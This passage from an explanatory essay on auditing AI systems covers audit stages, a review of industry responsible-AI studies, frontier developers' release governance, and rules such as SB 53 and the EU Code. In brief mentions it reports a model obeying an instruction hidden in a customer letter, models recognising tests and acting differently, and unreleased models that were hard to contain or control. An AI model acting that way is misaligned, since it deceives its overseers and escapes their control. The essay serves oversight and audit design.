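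**Mapping.** The auditors record who built each part and interview the people involved, because decisions that look sensible separately can cause problems together. For example, the product manager may have assumed that the payments team checks for duplicate refunds, while the payments team assumed that the model does. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each.

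**Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to gather the documents the team should already have. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which explains how the data was collected. If any documents are missing, the auditors can require the team to write them, and should mark them as written for the audit.

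**Testing.** The auditors try to provoke the failures on their list, then rank each failure by how likely and how severe it is. For the refund model, the result might look like this:

| Failure | Result of 200 attempts | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the same refund twice | 6 | Low: the lender loses a little money | Medium |
| Refuses a valid refund because the letter is badly written | 18 | High: customers lose money they are due | High |
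| Obeys an instruction hidden in a letter | 1 | High: attackers would repeat it | High |

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They also assemble a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions. The company's leaders then receive a summary report and may delay or cancel the product.

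Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Its auditors find that smile detection works less well for some groups. The company could retrain the system on more varied faces and leave the feature off unless a customer turns it on. The second is a tool for screening reports of child abuse. A missed case could leave a child in danger and a false alarm could separate a family, so the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

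Both examples are invented, so they show how the procedure works but do not test whether it prevents harm. The paper also does not specify which products should get a full audit or how close the error rates for different groups must be. A company can answer both questions if it has already ranked its models and set its limits.

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, prefer outside reviewers for this reason. They designed interview questions for everyone from executives to the people a system affects, and a rubric for judging the answers. They tried these on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that a public agency used to allocate housing assistance, and then interviewed six experts.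 They found problems specific to each system, but say that only larger and longer studies could establish the value of the process.

Outside auditors have fewer conflicts of interest than internal ones, but they often see only a model's outputs because companies protect their training data and earlier versions of the model as trade secrets. Internal auditors can produce documents that outside auditors later check, so a company with high-risk models has good reason to use both.

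### What 161 studies of industry practice found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how companies do this work. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" here covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants.

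Deng and colleagues found progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not think fairness or explainability was relevant to their jobs, but more recent participants usually did. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously.

Developers in early studies sometimes discovered a bias "by happenstance", but several studies since 2023 describe regular fairness tests and staff hired to run them. Some companies now count good documentation when they assess employees' performance.

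More than 120 of the studies report that people, including those assigned to responsible AI work, lack the necessary expertise. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without knowing what the measures meant. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. Deleting it would not remove bias at the lender if other inputs, such as part-time employment, were related to sex. An auditor who checked only that the column was missing might wrongly record the problem as solved.

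More than 120 studies also describe a lack of organizational support. Companies assigned their engineers to build products and left responsible AI teams understaffed, and product teams set deadlines that allowed only superficial tests. Start-ups had the most trouble because they were struggling to survive.

Over 100 studies report that the available guidelines and software are too general to use in daily development. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Many tools examine only a finished model's outputs, so they give little help with earlier choices, such as what to predict and which data to use.

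These counts measure how often researchers reported a problem, not how many companies have it. People who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The early and late studies also mostly questioned different people, which could explain some of the apparent progress. Only nine studies included anyone in Asia.

A larger gap is the lack of evidence about results. Interviews can show that a company has a review committee and that its staff find it useful, but not that fewer customers suffer harm. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts committees and documents without changing what it builds. They cite earlier research on how personnel departments responded to American anti-discrimination law with elaborate procedures that could leave the underlying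 practices unchanged.

A company could learn more about whether its audits reduce serious errors by staggering them. If the lender had 40 models, it could audit 20 at random this year and the rest next year, then compare how many serious errors customers reported in each group. It should not count the errors that auditors found, because auditing a model reveals more of its errors. With only 40 models, the comparison would detect a large effect but could easily miss a modest one. The lender should keep its riskiest models out of the experiment and audit them first.

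### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

Most of the 161 studies concern models that make predictions, and Deng and colleagues call for more research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Oversight is harder at these companies because even the people who build the models cannot fully explain them, and interpretability research helps only partly. Unlike the lender's directors, who can at least ask the provider's engineers for an explanation, a frontier developer's directors have no better-informed company to ask.

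Release decisions therefore depend heavily on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough at AI research to trigger further requirements. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". As assessments become more subjective, it matters more whether the people making them want the release to go ahead.

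Schuett argues that internal audit would help in three ways. First, auditors could find weaknesses in how a developer manages risk, starting with its tests for dangerous abilities. The developer may not test for some abilities, and laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. The people building the model often run the tests during training. Most tests measure only behavior, so their results could be misleading if a model recognizes a test and acts differently. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss the results and challenge interpretations that seem too favorable.

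Second, an audit function would give directors a source of information other than the executives. Schuett cites OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though he soon returned. Board members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett accepts that nobody can tell whether an audit function would have changed anything, so the case is more useful as an example of the problem than as evidence that auditing would solve it.

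Third, auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may not trust the manager who wants to release it, and may not want to send sensitive details to a journalist. It matters who receives the reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, for example, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also shared the decision on whether to release a model. Anthropic added other reporting channels in February 2026.

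Schuett concedes three limits.

- **Friction.** Auditors take up the time of senior researchers and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and Schuett thinks an audit could have added weeks or months. A delay may also save money. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.
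- **Capture by management.** Executives find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors and testers as well.
- **Dependence on individual skill.** Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Developers could teach AI to auditors or auditing to AI specialists, and Schuett suggests doing some of each.

These limits are serious, but only the last is much worse at a frontier developer than at a bank. Based on public information, Schuett had found no frontier developer with an internal audit function by 2024. In an earlier paper, he had found such functions at large technology companies, including Google's parent, Alphabet. But an audit department that checks Alphabet's accounts may never examine Google DeepMind's safety tests, so a developer should say whether it has internal auditors and what they cover.

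### Four choices in designing the audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses the practical questions that Schuett left open. It compares options for scope, sourcing, frequency and access, mostly by reasoning from auditing standards and a few cases.

An audit can cover the model (for example, whether its safeguards block harmful requests), the systems around it (such as controls against theft of its weights), or governance (including who approves a release and what the board is told). Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay current longer, but a company can pass one while its technical controls fail. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency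 Equifax had risk registers and written procedures but had not repaired a known flaw that attackers then used.

A company can use its own employees for internal audit, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company and can work inside its secure systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may be trying to sell the company consulting services, and it would need access to secrets. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of internal audit who brings in specialists. Monzo, a British bank, started with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A small lender could also start by outsourcing its audit function.

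**Frequency** has to match how quickly the systems change. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between annual audits. Auditing everything every quarter would exhaust the staff who answer auditors' questions. A developer could instead audit its governance once a year, use software to check its access logs continuously, and order a short review after an incident. Such reviews take about six to eight weeks, so an eight-week review would take about half the time between releases.

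Access limits what auditors can conclude. If they see only organization charts and policies, they can report only what the company intends to do. Procedures and technical documentation let them judge whether a control is well designed. They need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow the control, and test results, logs or the model itself to check whether it works.

Each step exposes more sensitive material, and stolen model weights could do great harm. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting access, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research, an outside group that tests for deception, see the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a developer refuses such access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can offer only limited assurance. A board should treat that statement as a finding itself, because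 it means nobody independent has checked whether the control works.

### Who can block a release

The companies' own documents describe three different arrangements.

| Company | Who decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025, with changes to May 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision before release; the trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports |
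| OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions |
| Google DeepMind (framework of September 2025) | A corporate governance body, which has to find the safety case adequate if the model has reached a critical level of ability | Internal councils at Google DeepMind and Google |

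Anthropic completely rewrote its 2025 policy in February 2026. Its public log of the changes lists no new power to veto a release. An amendment in April strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. The trust can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, approve the reviewers and expect regular briefings. It can therefore learn more before using its power over board seats, but it would probably use that power too late to stop a particular release.

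According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders who recommend safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can reject their advice. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the 2025 framework did not name the group's members. The board committee is more independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman no longer sits on it. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

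OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, bars the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level until further safeguards reduce that risk. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI also treats a model as having reached a dangerous level of ability when tests cannot rule that out. But the company decides what counts as acceptable, and most of its levels for loss of control over a model are still exploratory.

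Google DeepMind's rule comes closest to requiring approval in advance, because the company cannot release a model until someone accepts the model's safety case, a written argument that it is safe enough. Everyone who can accept the safety case works for Google or Google DeepMind.

In all three companies, the board could use its ordinary legal powers to stop a release if it knew of a reason to. But directors depend on what executives and advisory groups tell them, a problem Schuett wants internal audit to solve. The organization around them also changes. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, states that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may be handling the duties well, but an auditor would want a list matching each one to a named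 person.

### Duties under the EU Code, SB 53 and the White House accord

Outside rules now require some of this structure, though none of the three main texts gives an outsider a routine veto over releases.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Commitment 8 requires a signatory to assign responsibility inside the company for four tasks: overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. This structure resembles the three lines model with a board above it. Gomez and colleagues explain that the assurance has to reach the board or an equivalent body, but the company chooses who provides it. An internal audit function would satisfy this requirement, and some weaker arrangements might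 too.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they make sure that staff follow the procedures. They must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and update their directors on those reports every quarter. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an internal audit function or an outside audit.

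The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

| | EU Code, commitment 8 | SB 53 | White House accord |
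|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties in the AI Act | Binding state law | Voluntary |
| Internal duty | Assign responsibility for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance | Publish and follow a framework; protect staff who report dangers | Set up a safety team |
| Who checks the company | A person or group that the company chooses, reporting to its board | The state, using published documents and reports | Outside auditors that the company hires |

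Under the accord, the auditors arrive a month before the standards, so at first they will have little to measure a company against except its own policies. They could use January to find out which documents and people they will have access to. An audit that only executives read would add little, but it is too early to tell whether the auditors will report to the companies' boards, the government or the public.

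### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

Most of these procedures focus on release, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (November 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far stronger than the ones they sell, and struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees doubt that anyone can release these models safely. Some expect to solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training. Employees are also discussing whether the companies should keep future models for their own use.

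OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but argued that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe.

Anthropic's point is a good one, because an internal model may have access to the company's code and computers and may help build the next model. A rule that only blocks releases would not address those risks, and could even encourage a company to keep using a model it considers too dangerous to sell. Gomez and colleagues found that outside reviews had largely left out internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal use, in cases where a model might get around the company's oversight.

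Employees' opinions reported in the press are weaker evidence than test results, and employees may disagree because they have seen different tests. A board should still hear such warnings from its own auditors before reading them in the news. An auditor could ask the employees who run the tests whether they would approve the model, record their reasons without their names, and give directors the count. If 14 of 20 testers said no and the executives' report recommended approval, the directors would know to ask the executives about the disagreement.

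### Whether to rely on self-regulation

Developers have good arguments for writing their own rules. They know the most about their models, only they can test a model while it is still in training, and they can revise a policy in weeks. Deng and colleagues warn that fixed legal requirements can quickly become outdated. If a legislature had written a detailed test into law in 2024, that test would probably be outdated by now.

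Voluntary safety frameworks have also shaped the law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then drew on these frameworks.

The main objection is that a company can change its own rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of risk. Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy in February in response to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In April, it stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is a weaker commitment than an obligation to pause.

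OpenAI loosened its rules as well. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once said it would release no model above "medium risk". Under the framework of April 2025, it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause may be a realistic response to competition, since one company holding back might not make the world much safer. But if every developer adopted the same clause, a release by the least careful one would allow all the others to consider releasing similar models.

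A review that Anthropic published in October 2024 offers evidence both for and against relying on companies to audit themselves. The company checked its compliance with its own policy and disclosed several failures, which few companies do. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. But Anthropic also judged for itself that the failures posed minimal risk, and it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, which may well be right, but an independent auditor could have assessed that argument.

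Not every revision weakens a policy. Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy since 2023, and the April 2026 version gave the trust its new powers over outside reviews. Who can object to the changes matters more than how many there are, and at present mostly people inside the company can object.

Schuett concludes that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary, possibly including a requirement to have internal audit. The evidence supports at least the first conclusion. Developers should design most of the tests, because nobody else can do it as well, but they should not be the only judges of whether they passed. SB 53 lets California penalize a company that breaks its own framework, but this is only a partial remedy because a company could write an undemanding framework and follow it.

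Outside auditing is also only a partial solution. Deng and colleagues point out that evaluators are not truly independent when the company pays them and sets the terms of their work. The companies in the White House accord could reduce this problem by having auditors report directly to the board and letting them publish a notice if the company dismisses them or denies them access.

A developer could also promise that any relaxation of its safety limits will apply only to models it has not yet begun to test. It could still correct a limit that turned out to be wrong, but it could not loosen one to let a finished model pass. JPMorgan had no such rule in 2012, when it approved a new risk model for an office that was breaching its risk limit.
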